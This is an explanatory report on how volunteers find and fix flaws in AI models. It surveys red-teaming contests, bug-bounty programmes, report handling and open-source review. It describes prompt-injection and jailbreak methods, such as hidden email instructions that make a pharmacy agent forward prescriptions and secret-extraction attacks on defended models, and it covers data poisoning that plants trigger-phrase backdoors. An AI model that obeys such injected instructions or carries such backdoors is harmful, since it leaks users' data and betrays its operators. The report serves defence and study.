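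HackerOne advises parties who disagree about good faith to consult common practice, but Cathedral says it followed it. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed could examine the logs in confidence and rule on both the finding and the conduct. Under the May rules, Anthropic makes that decision itself. Cathedral has raised $160 million and can afford lawyers if it disagrees, but a volunteer would probably have to accept Anthropic's decision.

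## Can volunteers build defences as well as find flaws?

When volunteers only report a flaw, someone else has to fix it. In January 2026, Stenberg complained that many people who reported problems to curl argued at length that a finding was critical but rarely helped write a fix. Outsiders are even less able to repair a commercial model, since they usually can't retrain it. But they can write filters, instructions and tests, and several contests have measured how well such defences withstand other people's attacks.

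### Contests with defenders

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend simulated company networks against volunteer attackers. An automatic scoring system keeps checking that each network's services still work, according to *CTF for education* (2026). Without that check, a team could win by switching everything off, which is the equivalent of a chatbot refusing every question.

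A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, applied the idea to language models. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that 163 teams registered. Defenders had to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret. They could give the model extra instructions, write a short program that edited its answers, and have a second model edit them too. Each part was limited to 512 characters.

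The organisers tested whether each defended model could still answer general-knowledge questions, and also chatted with the models to catch defences that passed this test but ruined ordinary conversation. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted. Attackers could then practise on each defence as much as they liked before trying to extract the real secret. Each team that extracted the secret cut the defence's remaining value by 15%, so a defence that *n* teams had broken kept 0.85^*n* of its value.

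Attackers broke all 44 defences. Only 4% of their 137,063 chats succeeded, but attacking teams eventually broke about half of the defences they tried. On average, about 14 teams broke each defence, which would leave it with a tenth of its original value. All three winning defences used decoys, false secrets that the model would give away in place of the real one, but attackers worked out which secrets were false.

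This result is discouraging because the defenders had an easier job than most developers. They knew exactly which six characters to protect, whereas a filter for dangerous medical advice has to recognise an idea that people can express in many different ways. However, the models (GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) are now very old, and the defenders couldn't update their defences after the attacks began.

A newer contest, Security Arena, ran in March and April 2026. Entrants wrote programs to attack or defend the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026, *Adaptive Adversaries*). The attacking programs had up to ten tries at making each defended model do something forbidden, such as leaking a password. The final round used 21 scenarios that entrants hadn't seen.

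Attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against the organisers' basic defence and between 5.7% and 32.2% of the time against the 20 entries. The 5.7% is misleading because that team's defence failed technically in about half of its battles, which the researchers excluded. The runner-up lost 8.5% of 882 battles and handled 98% of ordinary requests on the first attempt. It therefore cut successful attacks by about 70% compared with the basic defence, without changing the model and apparently without making it much less useful. However, four entries did little or no better than the basic defence.

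Teams with stronger protection didn't generally do worse on ordinary requests. That is encouraging, but the ordinary requests came from the practice scenarios, and Jain and colleagues couldn't confirm that teams used the same version of their defence in both tests.

### Paying for lost usefulness

SaTML's usefulness test was pass or fail, so a team had no reason to preserve more usefulness than it needed to pass. Amazon made usefulness part of the score in a 2025 contest among ten university teams, which Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, describe. Amazon funded the teams, so they weren't volunteers in the strict sense. Five built attack programs, and the other five adapted a small coding model so that it wouldn't write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The defenders' score was

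*D* × (*U*/100)^4

where *D* is the percentage of conversations in which the defence held, and *U* is the model's usefulness as a percentage of what it was before the team changed it. Losing 10% of usefulness therefore cost a team about a third of its score. In the first tournament, one team held off 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of the model's usefulness, and scored 27. Another held off just 50.3% with no loss of usefulness and scored 50.

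The table shows the five defending teams' average results in each tournament of 5,000 conversations, and the total number of conversations in which a model failed in each way.

| Tournament | Attacks held off | Usefulness kept | Score | Helped with an attack | Wrote insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 90% | 48 | 587 | 967 |
| Second | 67% | 97% | 60 | 237 | 1,378 |
| Third | 73% | 98% | 69 | 178 | 1,039 |

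Most of the improvement in the score came from teams learning to protect the model without making it less useful. Sahai and colleagues conclude that the models became consistently safer. The share of attacks they blocked hardly rose, but the attackers were improving too, and from the second tournament they had 200 practice conversations with each defender. Help with cyberattacks fell by 70%, which is better evidence of progress. But part of that fall probably came from attackers focusing more on insecure code, which was easier to obtain.

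### From a finding to a lasting defence

Suppose a nurse who volunteers to test a pharmacy's chatbot finds that when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, the model treats the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the safe dose of a children's medicine. Somebody first has to reproduce the failure. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attacks and replayed each three times on the same model, and 67% of the replays succeeded. If the nurse's question triggers the error equally often, a single rerun has a one-in-three chance of looking fine even though nobody has fixed anything, while three reruns would all look fine only about 4% of the time.

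The next step is to test how widely the flaw applies by changing the medicine, the child's age and the wording. The chatbot may mishandle every weight in pounds, or only questions about one medicine. The nurse can then write varied questions that cover the real problem, and the developer can run them as a regression test on every new version. Whoever writes the repair shouldn't see all the questions, because they may then fix only those.

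The repair might be retraining by the model's developer, or a filter that makes the pharmacy's chatbot ask for the weight in kilograms. Either could cause new problems, so somebody has to check that similar but harmless requests still get through. This matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is dangerous, and a new filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. To show that a filter blocks fewer than 1% of harmless requests, a volunteer needs about 300 of them in a row to get through, since a filter that blocks 1% would pass that test only about 5% of the time.

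Amazon's contest is a well-documented case of people completing most of these steps, though they were funded students rather than volunteers. HokieTokie, a team from Virginia Tech, collected conversations in which its model had failed, identified the general strategies and topics behind them, used a language model to write similar examples, and retrained its model on those examples. Amazon also tested each team's model on harmless coding problems. It began disguising these problems with the attackers' methods so that a model couldn't pass by refusing everything that looked suspicious. By the second tournament, simple attacks that had worked in the first often failed. Amazon published the scores without team names, so outsiders can't tell how much HokieTokie's work contributed.

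The harmless tests were the hardest part to keep up. Sahai and colleagues couldn't write new ones as fast as the attackers changed their methods, so they recommended making writing them part of the attackers' job. Amazon has since done so in its second-year rules. According to its *Call for Proposals*, attacking teams must also simulate ordinary users, and they earn points for how human those users seem and for the usefulness of the applications those users build. Volunteers who find a jailbreak could similarly send a few innocent requests that resemble it.

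Some repairs are simple enough for anyone to write. After Security Arena, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defending models' instructions, telling them to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios involving forged approvals or similar claims of authority, they fell from 23 to zero out of 90, but in a scenario about leaking a password they stayed at 18 out of 45.

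The paragraph made no clear difference to ordinary requests, with the models giving helpful answers to 22 of 30 without it and 23 of 30 with it. But that test covered only ten topics, and the obvious danger is that a model will disregard later text that is correct. If a doctor corrects a dose at the bottom of a prescription, a chatbot with this instruction might follow the original dose. A regression test for the paragraph should include genuine corrections as well as forged ones.

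### Testing against people who adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, so Nasr and colleagues argue against evaluating defences with a fixed list of attacks. Jain and colleagues measured the difference on three commercial models and found that 0.3% of attacks succeeded on the first try, but 11.4% succeeded within 15 tries. In a separate comparison, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the model's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, but in none without that information, even with the same number of tries.

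Someone who contributes a filter should therefore explain how it works and let other people attack it repeatedly with that knowledge. The contributor's own tests are not enough, because they cover only the attacks the contributor thought of. Using several different attackers helps. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they used three times as many attempts.

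Some tests should also stay hidden, because defenders, like attackers, are tempted to prepare for the tests they can see. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that two Security Arena teams moved by at least 13 places between the public scenarios and the hidden ones. The team that fell had written an attack program that sorted scenarios into known types and used a prepared method for each, which suited the public set. The team that rose had used general methods.

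A contributed defence also needs someone to update it when attackers find a way round it. In Amazon's contest, teams could do this only between tournaments, and Sahai and colleagues suggest a continuous competition in which the programs are always online. This would reduce attackers' incentive to hold back good attacks for fear that defenders will train on them. *ACEA* (2026) describes a platform where people can register a defence they run themselves and have it attacked. Its two trials with independently published tools lasted only six and 26 rounds, so they show that the connection works but give little evidence of how good the defences were.

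### Open-source tools

Most volunteers will have more effect by improving a tool that somebody already maintains than by publishing their own. The testing tool garak, which NVIDIA maintains, is the easiest kind to contribute to because a contributor can add a set of prompts and code that detects failures in the model's answers, and reviewers can run both. Microsoft's PyRIT provides parts for building longer automated attacks. Microsoft's red team developed it for its own work, which is good evidence that professionals find it useful but not that volunteers have improved it.

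Open safety classifiers, meaning filters whose weights anyone can download, are harder to improve together. People do rely on filters built by others, as the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON test did with WildGuard. A volunteer can retrain a copy, but nobody can review changes to millions of weights as they would review a few lines of code. A more practical way to help is to contribute labelled examples, which the maintainers can inspect and use in training. The nonprofit ROOST maintains open-source tools for online safety, including some that companies first built for themselves. This keeps tools working after their original developers lose interest, which is probably worth more than another release.

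A contest in ordinary computer security shows how a volunteer's program can reach users. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, received 123 entries in a contest for AI tools that investigate break-ins. It has installed the top five in SIFT, its free collection of investigation software, which people download about 60,000 times a year. The download figure is for the whole collection, so it doesn't show how many people use the new tools, but the winners didn't have to find users or distribute the tools themselves. Better evidence of volunteers' value to garak or a filter would be the number of outside contributions that maintainers accepted and still ran a year later, and the failures those contributions caught.

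### When the contributor is hostile

Accepting code or data is riskier than accepting a report, because a malicious contribution can end up inside the defence, while a false report wastes a reviewer's time. An attacker may work for years to gain the trust needed to make such a contribution. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. The contributions were useful, and other accounts, perhaps run by the same people, pressed the overworked volunteer maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly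 test versions of Linux.

No reputation system would have flagged Jia Tan, whose record was excellent. Reviewing the public code would have given only partial protection, because the step that activated the backdoor was only in the packaged release. Projects can guard against this by building each release automatically from the public code and letting others check that they get the same result.

Data can also carry a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase, even though the largest model had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest. This suggests that an attacker does not need to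 control a fixed percentage of the data, as it had been natural to assume.

Suppose a developer trains a filter on 100,000 examples from volunteers and lets each person supply at most 1% of them. One person could then contribute 1,000, four times the 250 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed. Poisoning a filter might take more or fewer examples than poisoning their models did, so 250 isn't a safe threshold to copy, but a percentage limit gives less protection than it appears to. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the poisoning, because the filter behaves normally until someone uses the secret phrase.

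The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), another SaTML contest, asked people to repair models after this kind of tampering. Participants received models with backdoors but no training data, no clean copy and no information about what triggered the bad behaviour, according to Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. The organisers combined usefulness and backdoor removal into a score out of 100. The method they supplied, which averaged several compromised models together, scored 81. Six of the nine finalist teams beat it. The winner scored 91, while a model that had never had a backdoor scored 87.

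Nearly all of the winner's advantage came from tasks in which a model sorts text into categories, which is roughly what a safety filter does. On the two tasks that involved writing text, no entry beat the supplied method by a full point. The organisers also planted the backdoors before anyone designed a repair, whereas a real attacker who knew the winning method could try to make a backdoor that survives it. These repairs are therefore worth having as a second line of defence, but they don't make it safe to train on unchecked data from strangers.

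### Checking contributions

The 2024 SaTML contest had sensible rules for code from strangers. The organisers ran each filter program on dummy inputs and rejected any that crashed, took too long or returned something other than text. They also banned deliberately obscure code and read the submissions themselves, which was practical because each program was short. Automated tests catch broken code with little effort, while a human reader is more likely to notice code that works but has no good reason to be there.

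A second reviewer helps if they are independent of the author. The second maintainer of xz was the attacker, and a project with one tired maintainer can't get independent review just by requiring it. Experienced volunteers are well suited to provide that review, as is a company that depends on the software. Reviewers should also be suspicious of files that people can't read, since part of the xz backdoor was hidden in what looked like test data.

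The developer needs a record of who supplied each training example, when, and who approved it. If a contributor turns out to be hostile, the developer can remove all of that person's examples and retrain the filter. Without the record, the developer must either keep a filter that might have a backdoor or start over. A developer who wants to use a volunteer's finished filter should ask for the data and training code and repeat the training, because inspecting the weights won't reveal much.

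All of this takes reviewers' time, and AI has also made contributions easy to produce. Stenberg wrote in January 2026 that curl hadn't yet received the poor AI-written code that other projects were complaining about. By October, contributions made partly with AI had risen steeply. According to Stenberg, the quality was often mediocre and many people pasted in long AI-written explanations, perhaps because they didn't understand what their agents had produced. The maintainers responded by limiting each person to two open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) at a time, whether or not the person uses AI.

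Contributors can send another change as soon as the maintainers accept or reject one, so the limit doesn't restrict how much good work they can do over a year. It gives people a reason to finish what they start, and it stops one person from filling the queue. It works less well against someone with many accounts, and it would hardly have slowed Jia Tan, who spent two years earning the maintainer's trust.

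## What do AI developers' programmes accept from outsiders today?

A volunteer who finds a flaw in a commercial model may not find a programme that accepts it. The large developers pay outsiders mainly for attacks that have a concrete effect, such as stealing a user's data, and for a few jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon. They rarely pay for an answer that is only wrong, offensive or forbidden.

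| Programme | What it covers | Who may enter | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities | Anyone | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, ways round account bans | Anyone | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | A jailbreak that gets answers to every test question | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, security | Software vulnerabilities | Anyone outside sanctioned countries | Varies |
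| Anthropic, biology | New jailbreaks that work on a wide range of harmful questions | Invited or accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Security researchers | None announced |
| Google, AI products | Hijacked assistants, leaked user data, stolen models | Anyone | $20,000 |

The terms for Google and for Anthropic's biology bounty come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026.

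### Hijacked agents and stolen data

In March, OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers problems that could hurt someone but aren't software vulnerabilities. Suppose a pharmacy lets an AI agent read its email, and a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions that make the agent forward a customer's prescriptions. Whoever finds this attack can claim a reward if the agent is an OpenAI product and the attack works at least half the time. The technology journalist Tom Quinn puts the maximum reward at $7,500.

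Google pays for reports of similar attacks, such as a calendar invitation that makes someone else's assistant do things its owner didn't ask for. It pays more for a flaw in Google Search than for one in NotebookLM, its research tool.

OpenAI's announcement applies its 50% rule to hijacked agents, and the detailed terms allow less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the researcher can show it wasn't a fluke. The essay objects to the rule because a terrorist would need a jailbreak to work only once. The rule isn't aimed at that case, but the objection also applies to hijacking. Someone who emails 1,000 people an attack that succeeds 10% of the time will hijack about 100 agents.

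The rule does save reviewers work. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, whereas a reviewer would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a success from an attack that works 5% of the time. A reporter could do most of that work by supplying a log of several hundred tries, although curl's experience with fake debugging output suggests that reviewers would still need to check the log.

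Anthropic limits its public bounty to its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 rules require a working demonstration and let staff close false or purely theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "not applicable", which lowers the sender's score on HackerOne. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to add a warning to its documentation, compared with the $500 DEF CON's panel paid for a correction to the model card.

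Microsoft announced in December 2025 that critical vulnerabilities affecting its online services would qualify for a bounty by default, even if the faulty code came from another company. This helps someone who finds such a vulnerability in a library that one of those services uses, but it doesn't by itself make a jailbreak eligible.

### Why public bounties exclude ordinary jailbreaks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties. OpenAI's main reason has been the same since 2023: jailbreaks aren't separate bugs that can be fixed directly. TechRadar adds that OpenAI thought investigating them would take specialists a great deal of research. TechTarget reported that the 2023 rules made an exception for answers with a "directly verifiable security impact" on OpenAI's services. OpenAI also regards many jailbreaks as harmless, and its 2026 announcement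 cites those that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

There is also a practical reason. The DEF CON panel found that jailbreaks are easy to mass-produce, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could expect a great many. Because a fix often makes a jailbreak rarer without stopping it, the company might also pay repeatedly for variations on the same weakness.

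These reasons justify refusing most jailbreaks, but they are weaker when a jailbreak produces a dangerous answer. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. But it excludes jailbreaks mainly because they lack a specific remedy, so even a serious one could fail that test. The essay argues that developers should pay for any jailbreak that gives substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, even if it worked only once.

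Anthropic has tried grading hacking-related jailbreaks instead of excluding them all. Alongside the draft severity scale, it set up a HackerOne programme for people to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It mentioned no payment when it announced the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. With an agreed scale, a developer could accept reports of any jailbreak and dismiss those that give attackers nothing new, though somebody would still have to read the reports.

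A dispute in June 2026 shows why an agreed scale might help. A researcher shared supposed jailbroken answers from Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't produced some of them and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Outsiders could check the second point by looking for the same information elsewhere, but they would struggle to establish which model had written the text.

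Someone with an ordinary jailbreak can also submit it to Mozilla's 0DIN, which rates a jailbreak as more severe if it affects several vendors' models. A developer running its own bounty usually has no reason to reward an attack for also working on a competitor's model.

### Private bounties for the worst jailbreaks

Developers pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but mostly in private. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI offered the same top prize for GPT-5.5 but asked only five questions, all on biological safety. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000. It later limited testing to GPT-5.6.

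Cutting the number of questions from ten to five makes a given jailbreak much more likely to work on all of them. If it has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has about a 33% chance of working on all five (0.8^5) but only about an 11% chance of working on all ten (0.8^10). The prize may still be no easier to win, because the newer models may have better safeguards.

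Anthropic's severity scale gives a reason for concentrating on such broad jailbreaks. If causing harm takes several steps, a method that works on many tasks is more likely to help with all of them. But an attacker could use a different jailbreak for each step. OpenAI allowed for this in 2025 by offering a prize for succeeding with several prompts, but any reward for a partial success in its permanent programme is at OpenAI's discretion.

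A fixed set of questions also makes the reports easier to judge. Biologists can decide in advance what a dangerous answer to each question would contain, so nobody has to work out from scratch whether an unfamiliar text could help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic has run bounties of this kind since 2024, when it gave participants early access to unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* says the program started with invited researchers so that Anthropic could refine its process and respond promptly. That is a good reason for a small trial, but Anthropic's biology bounty still required relevant experience two years later. Anthropic made an exception in May 2025 with a public form. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats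 on social media or forums to report them. Anthropic promised a reply within seven days if the jailbreak worked, but no payment.

OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. This would probably have kept out a Melbourne lawyer before they became the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform. The essay suggests letting people without a record try their methods in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, and explain how they changed their approach along the way. An AI model could grade these trials. They would take more work than an application form but would measure the skill the developer needs.

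Accepted applicants must also sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. Keeping a working prompt secret makes sense because other people could use it. Secrecy about the communications is harder to justify, since a participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly refused a prize couldn't publish the exchange.

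OpenAI's security bounty had similar limits in 2023. Programmer DD reports in *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty* that researchers had to keep findings confidential until OpenAI authorised disclosure, which it typically did within 90 days.

Volunteers who want to use AI to look for software vulnerabilities face another access problem. The filters on Fable 5 are meant to block penetration testing and bug-bounty work, because attackers need the same help. Anthropic said it expected to keep blocking this work until it had better ways to give access only to people it trusts. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards. A hobbyist without an employer or a record of earlier work may have trouble passing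 that kind of vetting.

### What the programmes have produced

OpenAI has published the most about awards for ordinary software vulnerabilities. It had rewarded 209 submissions between April 2023 and March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*. The monthly average rose from about nine to 17, perhaps because OpenAI had more products to attack, more people were looking or their tools had improved. The totals exclude rejected reports, so they don't show how much reviewing each valid report required.

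OpenAI (2025) publishes entries in the CVE catalogue for vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products. The policy covers technical weaknesses that could compromise its systems, software or data. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text doesn't fit that description, so most model flaws have no equivalent public record.

OpenAI's safety bounty had made only six awards by mid-2026. The essay dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before the public launch, and reports that recent awards averaged $250, the minimum. Its preferred explanation is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why.

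There is even less information about the biology bounties. When OpenAI doubled the prize in July, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier one. Anthropic has been more open about its first test of constitutional classifiers, publishing the number of active participants and an estimate of their hours. Those figures matter because an unclaimed prize is good evidence for a safeguard only if many capable people tried to win it.

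Researchers can also wait a long time for an answer. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a researcher's complaint that Anthropic doesn't reply to emails about its mistakes and that one jailbreak still works. The researcher had described several ways around the protections in July, together with people from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute. This is only the researcher's account. But while Anthropic promises in its bounty rules to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, it sets no deadline there for jailbreak reports, which go to a separate email address.

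### Reporting flaws in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. A user who finds a flaw can protect their own copy without anyone's permission by adding a filter, changing the instructions or retraining the model. Protecting other users is harder because the developer can't recall old copies.

Some developers accept reports from outsiders. Meta's documentation for its Llama 3 models, published in 2024, gave separate addresses for reporting problems with the model, risky output and security vulnerabilities. At DEF CON, Ai2 let outsiders argue to a panel for changes to OLMo's model card, but the panel ran for only a weekend.

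Many people run a version of a model that somebody else has retrained and uploaded, perhaps under a false name. A reporter can narrow down the cause of a problem by sending the same input to the original model. If the original fails too, its developer should hear about the problem. If only the retrained version fails, the report should go to the person who retrained it, but they may have lost interest or never offered support. A fault in the program that runs the model should be reported to that program's maintainers, who are often easier to find.

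If nobody replies, the reporter can warn other users on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where most models have a public discussion area. A public warning would suit a finding about poor Spanish answers, but not a dangerous jailbreak, because attackers can read it too. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance can keep a lasting record in its database, but it can't make anyone fix the model.

### Flaws with no clear recipient

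It can also be unclear who should deal with a problem that affects many companies' products. In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security described dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that companies had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities that the researchers had publicly identified, but that many of those disclosed privately still had no fix. The researchers may have chosen to publicise vulnerabilities that companies had already fixed, so this doesn't show that publicity led to the fixes.

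Anthropic introduced the protocol, but other companies write much of the software that uses it. Alt Security could report each vulnerability to the company responsible for the product. But if the same mistake appears in 30 products, nobody has a duty to find them all or make sure their owners fix them. A volunteer could easily spend more time looking for the right contacts than it took to find the flaw. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports about agents that use the protocol, but testers must also follow the terms of any other company whose service is involved.

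Flaws that make a model less useful to some people are the hardest to find a programme for. Suppose a volunteer wants to report that the pharmacy chatbot gives poor medical answers in Spanish. The flaw doesn't involve a hijacked agent, stolen data or help with making a weapon. Google's and Anthropic's bounties both exclude hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up. The volunteer could ask OpenAI to consider the case individually, but would probably have to identify a specific remedy, which only the developer can find.

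The volunteer could click the thumbs-down button under each wrong answer, but this would report only single conversations, not the comparison between languages. The pharmacy can warn its customers or send Spanish speakers to a pharmacist. It could also pass the evidence to the model's developer, who may take more notice of a paying customer than of a stranger.

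## How could a lab or open-source project organise volunteer work?

The volunteer with evidence about the Spanish answers needs a developer prepared to receive it. Organisations have tried most of the necessary steps, but usually only a few at a time, so combining them into one process is still a proposal.

### From an invitation to a fix

The developer starts by publishing claims that outsiders can test. For example, a claim that pharmacists find serious errors in no more than 3% of the model's answers to common questions about medicines, in both English and Spanish, is easier to test than "works well in Spanish". A tester who finds serious errors in 9% of the Spanish answers then knows that the result matters, because it is above the published limit.

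The social media company Snap was even more specific when it tested its image generators with HackerOne's help. According to HackerOne, Snap wrote more than 100 descriptions of forbidden images and offered a bounty for each. Once somebody produced an image, Snap removed its description so that people would try the others. In a second exercise, it offered larger bounties for ten harder images, and only four of the 21 testers produced any. Precise targets make it easier to decide what to pay for, but they won't reveal harms the company hasn't thought of, so the developer should also accept reports that fit none of its claims.

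Next, the developer provides a short form and a few real reports, including one that was rejected and the reason why. The form should cover the claim, the model version, the number of tries and failures, and whether the reporter has already published the flaw. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know about prior publication to decide what was urgent, but only two of the 12 existing forms had a question about it.

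In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg adds that a person should write the report's first paragraph, explaining in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm it does. Anyone who can't do this doesn't yet understand the problem. An AI could also write the paragraph, so the rule will help honest reporters more than it deters careless ones.

There is little evidence that forms and examples improve reports. Beginners at DEF CON improved after experts returned their work with specific requests, which takes far more effort than posting a template. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes a compromise used in a project where students tested image generators. The organisers sent monthly feedback through the students' supervisors, with examples of good submissions and a list of overused ideas.

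The form should require a reproducer. When Anthropic reported the serious curl vulnerability on September 15, 2026, it included a packaged copy of the entire test setup, and the maintainers confirmed the problem within hours. Stenberg points out that maintainers need a reproducer anyway to test the fix, so if the reporter leaves it out, the maintainers have to build one themselves.

A machine can replay the reproducer before anyone reads the report. A software reproducer should run on an isolated computer, because a stranger's program may itself be an attack. For a model, the machine sends the recorded input to the recorded version many times and counts the failures. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne says reviewers can't rely on recreating a generative model's results, because they vary. Counting failures over many tries allows for that variation. If the report is about a failure rate, the developer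 should also try new questions of the same kind.

Automatic replay is less proven than the reproducer itself. Google required people to reproduce some memory errors with its testing service, but still had to stop accepting reports.

Reports that pass go to someone who can judge them. Longpre and colleagues' form, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form refers people who answer yes to the last question to the authorities and doesn't let them submit the material, because even possessing it may be illegal. The developer could add a question about language and subject, so that a Spanish-speaking pharmacist gets a report about medical answers in Spanish.

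The developer should also promise to reply to each report within a set time, perhaps acknowledging it within three working days and giving a verdict within two weeks, though these numbers are guesses. Curl's maintainers responded much faster in 2025, but they had far fewer reports then. The developer should also explain each rejection, as curl does, because a deadline alone could encourage reviewers to reject reports faster. The deadline for replying is separate from the date for publishing the flaw.

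Finally, the developer credits the finder and turns the reproducer into a test for future versions. Curl's maintainers routinely do both, and Snap added its testers' prompts to a safety benchmark. Curl's list of thanks includes more than 3,800 people (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*). The hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed valued other people's admiration, but that doesn't show that credit improves reports.

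### Will the reviewers have enough time?

Suppose the developer has three reviewers who together give 60 hours a week. They receive 30 reports a week, of which 10% are valid, and spend ten hours on each valid report and two on each invalid one. That takes 84 hours, so they fall 24 hours further behind every week. After ten weeks the backlog would take all three of them a month to clear. Automatic replay could change this in several ways:

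| What replay removes | Hours on valid reports | Hours on invalid reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| Half of the invalid reports | 30 | 27 | 57 |
| Half of the invalid reports and a third of the valid ones | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| A tenth of the invalid reports | 30 | 49 | 79 |

An average week's work takes 57 hours, which leaves the reviewers three hours to spare. But if each report has an independent 10% chance of being valid, four or more valid ones will arrive in about 35% of weeks, and the work will then take at least 66 hours. Two extra reports a week would also use up the spare time. The developer should plan for more than three spare hours or be ready to pause the programme.

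The 47-hour row looks best but is the most worrying, because the reviewers save ten hours when the machine discards a valid report. At that rate, they would lose about 52 valid reports a year. This could easily happen with a model that fails only some of the time. If an input causes a failure in 20% of tries, the machine needs 14 replays for a 95% chance of reproducing the failure at least once. Replay can also fail because the developer has updated the model or used different settings.

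When a replay fails, the machine should return the report as "could not reproduce" and let the sender add information without losing reputation points. A person should still read any report of serious harm, such as leaked prescriptions. The reviewers should also check a few rejected reports at random. In the 47-hour case, they would have time to check three a week, which would take about eight hours, and they would find a wrongly rejected report about once every five weeks.

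Replay may also remove far fewer invalid reports than the example assumes. It would probably have caught only four of the 40 invalid findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, a tenth, as in the table's last row. The other 36 were real bugs, and reproducing a bug doesn't show whether it endangers anyone. Replay is most useful against invented problems, which had nearly disappeared from curl's reports by late 2026.

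### A project that can't hire

An AI developer that needs 79 hours of reviewing can pay for more reviewers. Curl's security team had six people in October 2026. Members are unpaid and join by invitation, which some people decline. A few maintainers can work on curl full time because of support contracts, but they also have to develop the software.

A small team therefore needs a reporting system that wastes little of its time. When curl went back to HackerOne, Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, listed 12 requirements, which fall into six groups:

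| What curl's team wants | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reports that start private | Keeps them from attackers until there is a fix |
| Publication of every report afterwards, marked as valid or invalid | Lets anyone check the team's decisions |
| Discussion with the reporter and invited guests, plus a channel for the team alone | Lets the team ask for help, or talk about abuse in private |
| Labels such as "AI slop" | Lets the team count each kind of report |
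| Accounts, bans and limits on new or very active reporters | Controls how much arrives |
| Help with advisories, and a field for the project's own CVE number | Avoids duplicate paperwork |

Since October 26, the privacy requirement has applied only to serious vulnerabilities. Email is poorly suited to handling reports. The team found it hard to see which cases were still open, and it now refuses emailed reports.

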